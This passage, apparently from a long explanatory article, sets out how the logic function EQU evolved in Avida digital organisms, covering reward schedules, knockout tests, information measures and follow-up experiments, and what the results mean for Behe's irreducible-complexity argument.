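Some biologists saw little relevance in such work. Ray recalled an eminent British colleague saying, "It's just not biology". Ray thought that people mistook these systems for models of evolution, when he had meant to create another instance of it. Lenski told O'Neill that Avida was both, because its populations really do evolve and researchers can also use them to test general principles. Adami agreed that the programs were extraordinarily simple compared with living cells and had nothing like the machinery that turns genes into proteins. An instance of evolution is enough to test Behe's argument, because he claimed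 that selection could not build a certain kind of system, and his reasoning did not depend on what the parts were made of. Avida cannot show how often living things evolve such systems.

### Nine rewarded functions

An organism could speed up its reproduction by performing logic functions on the strings it received. Each function multiplied the organism's "merit", which started at 1 and determined how much computing time the organism received. Lenski and colleagues set each multiplier at 2^*n*, where *n* is the smallest number of nands that can perform the function. The table lists the nine functions and their outputs for the four-bit strings X = 1100 and Y = 1010.

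| Function | Returns 1 where | Output | Fewest nands | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | X is 0 | 0011 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | X and Y are not both 1 | 0111 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | X and Y are both 1 | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | X is 1 or Y is 0 | 1101 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 1110 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | X is 1 and Y is 0 | 0100 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | neither is 1 | 0001 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | X and Y differ | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
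| EQU | X and Y are equal | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

Organisms also earned rewards for NOT, OR_N and AND_N with X and Y exchanged, so an output of 1011 counted as OR_N just as 1101 did. They could perform the functions in any order, but earned the reward for each function only once per lifetime.

An organism received computing time in proportion to its merit and to the length of its genome. Its fitness was this income divided by the cost of an offspring:

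fitness = merit × genome length / instructions executed per offspring

The ancestor's fitness is 1 × 50/189, or about 0.26. A descendant with the same 50/189 ratio that could perform NAND would have a fitness of 0.53, and one that could also perform AND would have a fitness of 2.1, because the multipliers combine as 2 × 4 = 8. An organism that performed all nine functions would have a merit of 2^25, about 33.5 million. Including genome length in the formula keeps longer genomes from being penalized merely for taking longer to copy.

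These advantages are very large. In a well-mixed population, the descendants of a mutant that reproduces twice as fast as the rest could grow from one organism in 3,600 to about half the population in 12 generations. They spread more slowly on Avida's grid because offspring land only next to their parents. The same nine functions later became a standard setting called Logic-9, which *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) uses to study the effect of population size.

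An organism was rewarded for a function only if it got all 32 bits of the output right. The inputs included several examples of every combination of 0 and 1, and a random string would match the correct output about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Unlike an eye, which can see poorly at first and evolve to see better, EQU could not earn a partial reward when performed badly and then improve. The rewarded intermediate steps toward EQU were other complete functions.

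### Building EQU out of nands

Lenski and colleagues showed by exhaustive search that EQU takes at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The five operations below use the same X and Y as before.

| Operation | Inputs | Result | Rewarded function with this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = X nand Y | 1100, 1010 | 0111 | NAND |
| Q = X nand P | 1100, 0111 | 1011 | OR_N |
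| R = Y nand P | 1010, 0111 | 1101 | OR_N |
| S = Q nand R | 1011, 1101 | 0110 | XOR |
| P nand S | 0111, 0110 | 1001 | EQU |

Every string before the last is the correct output of a rewarded function. A program that computes P can output it and double its merit, and one that goes on to compute Q can multiply its merit by four. Instructions that help produce EQU can therefore be useful long before EQU evolves.

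The shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write, listed in their paper's supplement, has 19 instructions. Only five of these, all nands, perform logic. Three handle input and output, and the other 11 move strings between the registers and a stack, mainly because the processor would otherwise overwrite P, which is needed again at the end. The program cannot copy itself, and the researchers did not prove that no shorter one exists. Three of its instructions were already among the ancestor's blanks, so in principle 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into an organism that performs EQU.

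### From the ancestor to EQU in 111 steps

At the end of a run, the researchers could trace the most common genotype's line of descent, the unbroken chain of genotypes connecting it to the ancestor. They did this in most detail for one population. Its line of descent spanned many thousands of generations, and in 344 of them the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Each of those changes counts as a step, and EQU appeared at step 111, after 27,450 updates.

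Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Six steps combined two mutations, two combined three, and the rest were single mutations. Beneficial steps were far more common in this lineage than among Avida mutations in general, because the lineage was chosen for its success at the end and so contains the changes that selection kept.

Some of the early gains in fitness came from extra copy instructions, not from logic functions. A second copy instruction appeared at step 3, in the part of the genome that does the copying, and raised fitness by 36 percent. A third, at step 25, added 15 percent, and a fourth, at step 44, added 8 percent.

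The first logic function, NAND, appeared at step 17, when a nand instruction replaced one of the ancestor's blanks. The lineage had already acquired three input-output instructions, at steps 5, 6 and 16. None had earned a reward, and each of those steps changed fitness by about 1 percent or less. So even the simplest function needed parts that selection had not favoured for that function, but it needed so few that mutation and luck could supply them.

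Thirteen steps on the way to EQU gave an organism a function its parent lacked. The table below comes from the step-by-step record Lenski and colleagues published. Its last column gives the organism's fitness divided by its parent's.

| Step | Update | Gained | Lost | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1,118 | NAND | | 2.01 |
| 20 | 1,252 | OR_N | NAND | 2.01 |
| 22 | 1,289 | NAND | | 2.00 |
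| 34 | 2,786 | NOT | | 2.00 |
| 40 | 3,808 | AND | NOT | 2.00 |
| 42 | 3,939 | AND_N | | 8.00 |
| 56 | 7,565 | NOR | AND | 4.00 |
| 61 | 9,399 | NOT | | 1.98 |
| 85 | 16,769 | OR | OR_N | 1.98 |
| 87 | 16,900 | OR_N | NAND | 2.00 |
| 96 | 21,032 | NAND | | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22,404 | AND | | 2.90 |
| 111 | 27,450 | EQU | AND | 8.00 |

The reward multipliers explain most of these fitness values. At step 56 the organism gained NOR, which multiplies fitness by 16, and lost AND, which multiplies it by 4, so its fitness rose fourfold. At step 100 it gained AND, but its fitness rose only 2.9-fold instead of fourfold because it also became less efficient at copying itself.

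In six of the 13 steps, the lineage lost a simpler function as it gained a more valuable one, and it gained NAND three separate times. These losses would be expected if the functions shared instructions, because a change that put some of those instructions to a new use could disrupt an old function.

In the five-nand construction, XOR is the last result computed before EQU, but the lineage never performed XOR before it performed EQU. By step 100 it could perform all eight simpler functions except XOR. The rewards therefore helped the lineage build up useful code without requiring it to follow one particular route to EQU.

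EQU itself came from one mutation, which replaced an input-output instruction with one that stores a copy of a register on a stack. The new function multiplied merit by 32 and the simultaneous loss of AND divided it by 4, so fitness rose eightfold. The step just before had removed NAND and roughly halved fitness. The lineage later regained the lost functions and performed all nine from step 306 onwards. Its final genome had 83 instructions.

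### Does EQU count as irreducibly complex?

The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. To find out which ones were necessary for EQU, Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, ran the altered program, and recorded which functions it could still perform. For 35 of the 60 instructions, the replacement left the organism unable to perform EQU.

Those 35 instructions fit the definition of irreducible complexity that Behe published in 1996, since they work together and each one is necessary for EQU. The organism's other 25 instructions don't change this, because the definition applies to the system, not the whole organism.

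EQU also seems to pass Behe's later test, that a system must necessarily have several parts. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and no single instruction performs it even weakly.

Contrary to what Behe's argument predicts, selection could keep the earlier stages even though none of them performed EQU, because simpler functions also earned rewards. Of the 35 essential instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the organism was still performing. Eight of the 35 came unchanged from the ancestor, including three that the organism needed to copy itself. The other 27 evolved, 26 of them before any organism on the line performed EQU, and the final mutation supplied the last one.

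This is co-option, and Muller's process is not needed to explain the result, because EQU depended on all 35 instructions in the first organism that performed it. The experiment is therefore evidence about the indirect route, which Behe thought unlikely for systems with many parts. With these rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU by such a route, and the function typically had more than two dozen essential parts.

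The lineage has some irreducible complexity under Behe's second definition, which counts unselected steps, because the harmful change at step 110 was necessary. But that complexity was not enough to prevent EQU from evolving.

The 35 essential instructions are nearly twice as many as the 19 in the hand-written program. A removal test shows how many parts a particular design depends on, which may be many more than the task requires.

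EQU persisted to the end of the run, even though any one of 35 different replacements could destroy it. An organism that lost EQU lost a 32-fold multiplier, and its descendants could not compete with those of its neighbours. In O'Neill's article, Lenski replied to opponents of evolution that the study did not address the origin of life, and that mutation and selection could produce quite complex features provided the environment also favoured some of the transitional forms.

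### Twenty-three different solutions

A single lineage could have been a fluke, so the 23 populations that evolved EQU are stronger evidence than the case study alone. Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent in each population and found the first organism on it that performed EQU. That organism was between 51 and 721 steps from the ancestor. Even the shortest path was indirect, since 16 mutations might have been enough.

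In 19 populations the first organism to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. These mutations included replacements, insertions, deletions and a small duplication, and the replacements used 10 of the 26 instructions. Many different changes could therefore complete the function, depending on what a genome already contained.

The genomes also varied greatly in length, from 49 to 356 instructions when EQU appeared, and most had grown since the ancestor. Knockout tests found between 17 and 43 instructions essential to EQU, with a median of 28. The lowest count is smaller than the 19 instructions in the shortest program the researchers could write because that genome was partly redundant. If either of two instructions can do the same job, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary, so the counts are minimums. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital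 Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, is slightly wrong to describe 17 to 43 as the number of instructions that the solutions used.

Redundancy affects Behe's criterion in the same way. A system with a spare copy of one part may still work when that part is removed, so it would not count as irreducibly complex, even if it is as elaborate as a system that does. Losing the spare would make it irreducible without adding anything.

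Simpler functions preceded EQU in every case. The parents of the first EQU organisms performed between four and eight of the eight simpler functions, with a median of seven. None of these functions was present in all 23 parents, so the researchers concluded that none was essential. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a parent that lacked a function might have had an ancestor that performed it, and might still carry the code. The researchers tested this directly in separate runs where one or two functions earned no reward.

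In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it also destroyed at least one simpler function, and in 13 it made copying less efficient. If EQU had earned no reward, 20 of the 23 mutations would have lowered fitness. So a valuable new function can spread even when the mutation that produces it damages several old ones. In the case study, the lineage had time to repair the damage afterwards.

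EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs, or 46 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-fifths. In a later set of 50 runs, with similar settings but a longer ancestor of 100 instructions, it evolved in 24. The result therefore does not seem to be due to chance or to depend on the exact length of the first genome. Rewarding other functions did matter, since EQU evolved in none of 50 further populations where it was the only function rewarded.

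### Gradual information, sudden function

A parent that cannot perform EQU at all can produce an offspring that performs it perfectly, using dozens of essential instructions. In *On the Gradual Evolution of Complexity and the Sudden Emergence of Complex Features* (2008), Charles Ofria, Wei Huang and Eric Torng argue that the information behind such a trait accumulates gradually, even though the trait itself appears suddenly. Huang had developed the measure they used and an earlier version of the analysis in her doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Biological Complexity with Digital Organisms* (2005).

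The measure starts from an idea that Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) had applied to digital organisms in *Evolution of biological complexity*. They equate a genome's complexity with the amount of information it stores about its environment. A position in the genome stores no information if the organism would do equally well with any instruction there, and the most it can if only one instruction will do, because the environment has ruled out all the alternatives.

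They had estimated this from how much each position varied across a population. But a successful mutant's descendants all inherit its whole genome, including the parts that do nothing. For a while, every position looks as though selection had fixed it, so the estimate is too high. Huang avoided this error by working from one genome at a time.

Her method takes a position and makes all 26 versions of the genome that differ only there. It runs each version alone to measure its fitness, *w*. It then predicts what fraction of a very large population, *p*, would carry each version once mutation and selection had balanced. For version *j* that fraction satisfies

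*p*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ/*w̄*)(1 − μ) + μ/26

where *w̄* is the average fitness and μ is the mutation rate at that position. The first term is the share that version *j* produces by copying itself correctly, and the second is the share that arrives by mutation. If a version is fitter than the original, the method treats it as equally fit, because the genome has not yet acquired the information that would make it better.

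The next quantity is the uncertainty, or entropy, about which instruction the position would hold:

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂₆ *p*ⱼ

With logarithms to base 26, *H* is 1 when all 26 instructions are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The information at the position is 1 − *H*, measured in what Huang calls complexity units. If two instructions work equally well and the other 24 are lethal, then, ignoring new mutations, each of the two has a frequency of one half, *H* is 0.21, and the position holds 0.79 units. If 13 instructions work equally well and the other 13 are lethal, the position holds only 0.21 units. The information in the genome is the sum over all positions.

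Huang compared the two methods in populations of different sizes. At the end of the runs, the older method's estimate was higher than the new method's by an average of 21 units with 900 organisms, 10 units with 3,600, and 1.6 units with 14,400. We would expect this if small populations contained too few of the possible variants, and it suggests that the new method is more accurate.

To find how much information EQU uses, she measured the information in the same genome under four sets of rewards. Subtracting the amount measured when every function except EQU is rewarded from the amount when all nine are rewarded gives the information that only EQU uses. Subtracting the amount when nothing is rewarded from the amount when only EQU is rewarded gives all the information EQU uses, including any it shares with other functions.

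In one typical run, EQU appeared at update 24,891, and the organism lost AND at the same moment. EQU used 32.9 units, of which 23.0 also served other functions and 9.9 served only EQU. The genome as a whole held only 4.9 units more than its parent's, because the other 5.0 had previously served functions that the organism could no longer perform. The table compares this run with the average for the 24 populations that evolved EQU in Huang's experiment.

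| Source of the information EQU uses | One run | Average of 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with functions the organism still performs | 23.0 | 19.4 |
| Taken over from functions it has lost | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| New | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Total | 32.9 | 26.8 |

On average, 72 percent of EQU's information was still in use for other functions, 22 percent came from lost functions, and less than 6 percent was new. In the case study's knockout tests, 13 of the 35 instructions essential to EQU served no simpler function that the first EQU organism could perform. Huang's averages suggest that many such instructions had been used for functions that were lost when EQU appeared, rather than being idle until then. Ofria likewise says in a later talk, *The Evolution of Biological Complexity in Digital Organisms*, that much of the information behind a complex trait was already in the genome as part of simpler traits.

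However, the figure for new information is probably somewhat too low. It is the net change in the whole genome, so any information the organism lost cancels an equal amount that it gained. In three of the 24 runs, the net change was negative because the lost functions had contained more information than EQU added. The method also tests one position at a time, so like the knockout test, it misses instructions that can replace each other, a limitation Huang acknowledges. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the main result, since the information that EQU shared with surviving functions alone is nearly three-quarters of the total.

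Huang also measured how much information a single helpful mutation can add. At each of three times during the runs, she tested 100,000 random mutations, each in an organism picked at random from her 50 populations. In the two earlier samples, larger gains were exponentially rarer than smaller ones. Mutations hardly ever added even half the information that EQU needs, so it was practically impossible for one mutation to produce EQU from nothing.

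She then repeated the test on organisms that had evolved without any rewards for logic, placing them and their mutants in the environment with all nine rewards. The gains followed a similar exponential pattern, so rewarding simpler functions had not made individual mutations add much more information. The rewards had instead filled the genomes with working code, so that a mutation of ordinary size could complete EQU.

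## What happened when the simpler functions earned nothing?

Lenski and colleagues tested how much the rewards for simpler functions mattered by taking some of them away. EQU still multiplied merit by 32 in every environment, and only the list of other rewarded functions changed. Organisms could still perform an unrewarded function and pass its code to their offspring, but the code gave them no advantage.

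### Removing one or two rewards

Lenski and colleagues ran ten populations in each of 36 environments, which covered every way to leave one (8 environments) or two (28 environments) of the eight simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 percent, and in at least one population in every environment.

EQU evolved even when XOR earned nothing, and also when XOR and any one other function earned nothing. XOR would seem the function most likely to be indispensable, since it is the last result before EQU in the five-nand construction. One success is enough to show that a reward wasn't necessary, so selection did not have to favour XOR, though the organisms may still have computed it on the way.

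It is less clear whether removing one or two rewards made EQU harder to evolve. With all eight rewards in place, 46 percent of populations evolved it, compared with 34 percent when one or two were removed. Lenski and colleagues call this "only slightly less". If the missing rewards made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 8 percent of the time. But 50 runs are too few to measure the effect well, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 3.

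Later runs give mixed evidence on whether removing one or two rewards makes EQU less likely to evolve. In a set that started from a longer ancestor, 24 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Including that set brings the rate with all rewards to 47 percent, and chance alone would then produce the gap between the two conditions only about 2 percent of the time. But Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, repeated the experiment with all the rewards in a newer version of Avida, and only 67 of 200 populations (33.5 percent) evolved EQU. This is almost exactly the rate Lenski and colleagues found with one or two rewards missing, so a change of software version may matter as much as the loss of those rewards.

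Ten populations per environment are also too few to show which functions helped most. If one of the ten populations evolves EQU, the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent.

### Rewarding only EQU

Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 populations in which EQU was the only rewarded function. None of them evolved it, whereas 23 of the 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions did. If the simpler rewards made no difference, the chance of all 23 successes falling in that group would be about 4 in a billion.

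The populations that failed tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each against 12.2 million with all the rewards, because their genomes tended to be shorter and their generations faster. Both numbers are tiny beside the 26^50, or about 5.6 × 10^70, possible genomes of 50 instructions. The successful populations searched the same space with fewer attempts, so its size cannot explain the difference in outcomes. The rewards made the difference by changing which part of the space the populations searched.

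The mutation rate shows how little mutation can achieve without selection. The shortest known program for EQU is 16 instruction replacements away from the ancestor. Each copied instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into one of 25 others, so a given replacement at a given position occurred in about one birth in 10,000. At the ancestor's rate of reproduction, a run contained about 57 million births, so a given replacement would happen about 5,700 times. Two given replacements would happen in the same birth about once in every two runs, and three about once in 17,500 runs.

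Many other sets of mutations would also produce EQU, which improves the odds. The mutations can also arrive over many generations, as long as the early ones last until the later ones occur. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) provides direct evidence on how well unrewarded code survives. Nelson and Sanford ran 20 populations of up to 3,600 organisms each for 10,000 generations, with no rewards for any function. They started from an ancestor of 100 instructions and used a higher mutation rate.

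| Function | Runs in which it arose, out of 20 | Average peak number of organisms performing it |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 20 | 97 |
| NAND | 20 | 61 |
| OR_N | 20 | 27 |
| AND_N | 20 | 11 |
| AND | 19 | 5 |
| OR | 16 | 3 |
| NOR | 12 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 |
| EQU | 0 | 0 |

Mutation alone produced seven of the eight simpler functions, but without a reward they failed to spread. At its peak, NOR was typically present in two organisms, so any mutation that built on its code had to occur in one of those two or their few descendants before neighbours overwrote them. If NOR multiplies fitness by 16, its carriers can take over much of the grid, and the same mutation could then occur in any of thousands of organisms.

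Selection is also needed to keep a function once a population has it. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports that when organisms could already perform EQU but only OR earned a reward, all 100 populations lost EQU. The same happened when only AND earned a reward. Shared code can slow such losses. When EQU earned a reward and selection opposed AND, only 47 of 100 populations lost AND, presumably because many mutations that would have removed it also damaged EQU.

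Chance still affects individual runs. *An Avida-ED digital evolution curriculum for undergraduate biology* describes students comparing runs with and without a reward for NOT. The reward generally made NOT more common and more likely to persist, but some students' own pairs of runs did not show this.

Zero successes in 50 runs also doesn't mean that success was impossible. If each population had a chance *p* of evolving EQU, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

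*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so the result is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Even that would be only an eighth of the rate with all the rewards. The mutation arithmetic suggests that the true rate is far lower, but many more runs would be needed to measure it. Critics of Avida agree about the direction of the effect. Ewert, Dembski and Marks, in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, report that Avida performs worse without the rewards for functions that need fewer nands.

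### Between two missing rewards and eight

Together, the two 2003 experiments imply that some intermediate steps had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, at least at any appreciable rate, but that different sets of steps could be enough.

It is unknown how many of the simpler functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Each of the eight can be rewarded or not, which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations, and Lenski and colleagues tested 38 of them. The other 218, with three to seven rewards missing, might show a gradual decline or a sudden collapse in how often EQU evolves. It would be especially useful to know whether rewarding a few easy functions helps more than rewarding a few that are nearly as hard as EQU, a comparison Walker proposed as future work.

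Walker ran a related experiment in which all nine functions remained eligible for rewards, but each organism could earn rewards for at most three different functions. EQU evolved in 17 of 200 populations, compared with 67 of 200 without the limit. Part of the drop may have occurred because an organism that had already earned three rewards gained nothing by adding EQU, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer intermediate steps.

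The same limit hindered the evolution of EQU much less when the reward for a function shrank as more organisms performed it. Walker tied each function to a supply of resources that organisms used up. A common function such as NAND might then multiply an organism's rate of computation by only 1.19, while the first organism to perform EQU still received the full 32-fold increase. EQU evolved in 167 of 200 populations without the limit, and in 131 of 200 when organisms could earn only three rewards at a time.

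Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, removed the graded scale of rewards. Their organisms needed to perform only one function to obtain resources, and harder functions gave them no more resources than easy ones. All the populations began with NOT. After 500,000 updates, five times as long as the 2003 runs, none of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

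The researchers then added parasites, which were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one function, and it took 80 percent of the host's computing time. With parasites present, EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations. A host escaped infection by switching to a function that no parasite performed, so a new function was valuable as long as the parasites lacked it.

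The parasites often came to perform four or five functions each, so hosts that switched back and forth between two easy functions would still have risked infection. Most of the functions left to try were harder. Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only a single mutant host or parasite at each round, which removed the variety of parasites. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites. In the original experiments, the parasites created an advantage for each successive function, even though nobody had assigned larger rewards to harder ones.

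### How large does a reward have to be?

The rewards in the 2003 study were enormous by biological standards, since even the smallest doubled an organism's fitness. Nelson and Sanford asked what happens when the rewards are smaller. They gave all nine functions the same reward and ran 20 populations at each of eight reward sizes. They measured the size as a fitness effect, the proportional increase in fitness, so a function that doubles fitness has an effect of 1 and one that raises it by 5 percent has an effect of 0.05. They counted a function as having evolved if at least half the organisms performed it at the end.

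No functions evolved when the rewards had effects of 0.075 or less. At 0.25, an average of 5.8 of the nine functions evolved, and Nelson and Sanford estimated that half would evolve at about 0.2. They also reduced the rewards for populations that had already evolved under the normal ones. These populations kept an average of 7.65 functions at 0.25 and none at 0.075 or less.

Genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is from one generation to the next, is probably not the main reason for this threshold, although Nelson and Sanford attribute the losses below it mainly to drift. Drift does occur in Avida, where an offspring may overwrite a fitter neighbour by chance. But by the rule they quote from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, drift dominates when the fitness effect is smaller than 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size. For 3,600 organisms that is about 0.00014,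 less than a thousandth of the threshold they measured. The grid may make the effective population smaller than 3,600, but hardly a thousand times smaller.

Mutation is a better explanation. The default settings gave each copied instruction a 0.0075 chance of changing, three times the rate of 2003, and an offspring of the ancestor had 0.85 mutations on average. Suppose that a function depends on *L* instructions and has a fitness effect *s*. The fraction of offspring that lose it is roughly *u* = 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^*L*. In a population so large that drift doesn't matter, selection and mutation balance when the share of organisms performing the function is

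*x* = 1 − *u*(1 + *s*)/*s*

The table shows what this implies for functions of different sizes.

| Instructions the function needs | Offspring that lose it | Smallest effect at which it persists | Smallest effect at which half the population performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 14.0% | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last column is close to what Nelson and Sanford observed, even though the calculation leaves out drift. The calculation is only rough because it also ignores insertions and deletions, which would raise the threshold, and mutations that restore a lost function, which would lower it. At the mutation rate used in 2003, a function that needs ten instructions could persist in half the population with an effect of about 0.05 instead of 0.17.

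One of Nelson and Sanford's experiments fits this explanation. Under the normal rewards, they reduced the mutation rate from 0.85 to 0.5 per genome, and the average share of organisms performing an evolved function rose from 84.5 to 90 percent. They did not measure the threshold again at the lower rate, which would have been a more informative test.

Sanford is a plant geneticist who supports intelligent design, and the paper extends its conclusions well beyond Avida. It argues that mutations of small effect can be "a substantial barrier to progressive evolution by natural selection" and that the build-up of slightly harmful ones threatens human health. The measurements don't support such a general barrier, because the threshold depends on the mutation rate and on how many instructions a function needs. The paper cites a mutation in *E. coli* that raised fitness by only about 1.4 percent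 and took over within 2,000 generations. That mutation disabled the use of a sugar, so mutation and selection pushed in the same direction, whereas in Avida mutations steadily destroyed the functions that selection favoured.

Nelson and Sanford's criticism of the size of the rewards is sounder. Under the default settings, average fitness rose about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations, whereas they cite a gain of about 75 percent for *E. coli* after 20,000 generations. The 2003 results therefore don't show how often EQU would evolve if each function helped only slightly. Nelson and Sanford's own experiment doesn't show this either, because it rewarded EQU no more than NOT.

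A reward's size relative to the other rewards also matters. Most mutations that produced EQU in the 2003 study destroyed a simpler function, and under the original reward scale that trade could be a net loss. A mutation that gained EQU but lost both NOR and XOR would multiply merit by 32 and divide it by 256, leaving the organism with an eighth of its parent's merit.

Walker tested whether trades of this kind were holding populations back. Raising EQU's multiplier from 2^5 to 2^21 made it worth more than all eight simpler functions together, which multiply merit by 2^20. EQU then evolved in 100 of 200 populations instead of 67. A steeper scale, from 2 for the simplest functions to 2^81 for EQU, rewarded giving up any number of simpler functions for a harder one. With that scale, 136 of 200 populations evolved EQU. The second change helped more because it removed the penalty for every such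 trade, including those made long before EQU appeared.

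## Must every step be an improvement, or lie in the direction of the goal?

The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced in most detail got worse just before it evolved EQU. The loss of NAND at step 110 roughly halved its fitness, and the mutation at step 111, which gained EQU and lost AND, multiplied it by 32/4, or 8. Ignoring small changes in how efficiently the organisms copied themselves, the two steps together changed fitness by a factor of

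1/2 × 32/4 = 4

The loss at step 110 was necessary, because the mutation at step 111 would not have produced EQU without it.

The organism at step 110 still worked, but only half as well as its parent. Selection had started to favour its neighbours, but it had a descendant with EQU before they replaced it. This step fits neither Darwin's requirement that every grade of the eye be useful to its owner nor Behe's assumption that selection can keep only stages that work.

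On this line of descent, 18 of the 110 steps that preceded EQU were harmful. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) point out that most of these lowered fitness by less than 3 percent. They also explain why a harmful mutation on a successful lineage need not have contributed to its success. Selection is weak against small losses, so in a population of only 3,600 some slightly harmful mutations will spread by chance. A harmful mutation can also hitchhike, spreading because it is in the same genome as a very helpful one. Avida organisms in these runs inherited their whole genome from one parent, so the two mutations could not easily separate.

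The loss of NAND was different because EQU depended on it. Barton and Zuidema count 3 such cases among the 23 populations that evolved EQU.

### How often a harmful mutation gets rescued

Suppose that a harmful mutation occurs in a fraction μ₁ of births and lowers fitness by a proportion *s*. Barton and Zuidema reason that it will last for about 1/*s* generations before selection removes it. If a second mutation, with a rate of μ₂, occurs in one of the carriers during that time, and the two are very useful together, selection will spread the pair. Such pairs arise at a rate of about

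μ₁ × μ₂ / *s*

per birth, whereas a single helpful mutation arises at a rate of μ₁.

In the 2003 runs, a given replacement at a given position occurred about once in 10,000 births. The table shows how long different events would typically take to occur at that rate in a population of 3,600. A run lasted about 15,900 generations.

| Event | Rate per birth | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
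| One given mutation | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| A given pair, where the first mutation lowers fitness by 3% | 1 in 3 million | 830 |
| A given pair, where the first mutation lowers fitness by half | 1 in 50 million | 13,900 |

A particular pair of mutations like the one at steps 110 and 111, with an equally harmful first mutation, would therefore occur about once per run. The wait would be much shorter if many different changes worked. Each position mutated at a rate of 0.0025, so if any change at each of two positions were enough, the last row's 13,900 generations would fall to about 22. These figures measure only the wait for the pair to appear, and a neighbour may still overwrite the first organism that has it.

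A particular pair of mutations in which the first is harmful is 5,000 times rarer than a particular single mutation, but there are many more pairs to try. A genome of 50 instructions has 1,250 possible single replacements and about 766,000 possible pairs of replacements. Barton and Zuidema suggest that a population may use up the helpful single mutations and then have to wait for a helpful pair.

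They doubt that most living things could rely on such pairs, because mutation rates at any one place in a real genome are much lower. Suppose each of two mutations occurs once in a billion births, which is a high estimate for one particular change to one letter of a bacterium's DNA. If the first halves fitness, the pair occurs in 2 of every 10^18 births, or about once every 500 million generations in a population of a billion. Their doubt is convincing for animals with populations in the thousands or millions. It is weaker for microbes when the first mutation does little harm. If that mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent and the population is a trillion, the same formula gives a wait of about 10,000 generations.

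There is some evidence of such pairs in nature. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, contain long RNA molecules that fold up by pairing one base with another. Barton and Zuidema cite comparisons between species which show that when one base of a pair changes, its partner tends to change soon afterwards. The first change does harm by breaking the pairing, and the second restores it. This is good evidence that evolution can get past a small drop in fitness, though the result is the old structure with different bases, not a new function.

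Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, simulated a population of RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially helpful ones, without impeding improvement. This was partly because other changes in the same molecules made many of the harmful mutations helpful while they were still spreading.

### Evolution without harmful mutations

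Biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape, with similar genomes close together. A population that climbs whenever it can may end up on a low peak, where no single mutation leads uphill, even if there is a higher peak elsewhere. It can leave by following a level ridge of neutral mutations, if there is one. Otherwise it has to cross a valley of less fit genomes.

*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested whether Avida populations need to cross valleys by comparing normal populations with populations in which harmful mutations could not occur. Arthur Covert had developed the method for his doctoral thesis, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010). The software measured the fitness of each mutant offspring before letting it into the population, and intervened if the offspring was less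 fit than its parent.

The software can block a harmful mutation by giving the offspring its parent's genome, but this lowers the total number of mutations. It can instead keep drawing new mutations until one is acceptable, but then other kinds of mutation become more common, including lethal ones. Covert used both methods. He also ran versions that allowed losses of less than 1 percent, and one that replaced lethal mutations as well as harmful ones. The five treatments and the unrestricted control each had 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms, which ran for about 45,000 generations with the usual nine rewards.

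The unrestricted populations reached a significantly higher median fitness than the populations in any of the five treatments, even though the treatments removed only harmful mutations. But every treatment had at least one population that matched the highest fitness among the unrestricted populations. So populations could reach that fitness without a harmful step, but those restricted to doing so usually didn't get there in time.

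Covert then removed other kinds of mutation in the same way. Removing lethal mutations made no significant difference. Removing neutral mutations significantly lowered final fitness when "neutral" included every effect smaller than 1 percent, but the result was less consistent when it included only mutations with no effect at all. Populations without neutral mutations kept more of the harmful mutations that later became useful, which seems to have partly made up for the loss. When Covert removed both neutral and harmful mutations, so that every step had to be an improvement, populations hardly adapted.

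That last treatment comes closest to testing the strictest reading of Darwin's requirement, under which each change must help as soon as it occurs. In Avida, a population held to that rule makes almost no progress. Most of the variation it loses is probably neutral. In the case study, 48 of the 111 steps up to EQU were neutral and 45 raised fitness.

### Which harmful steps mattered?

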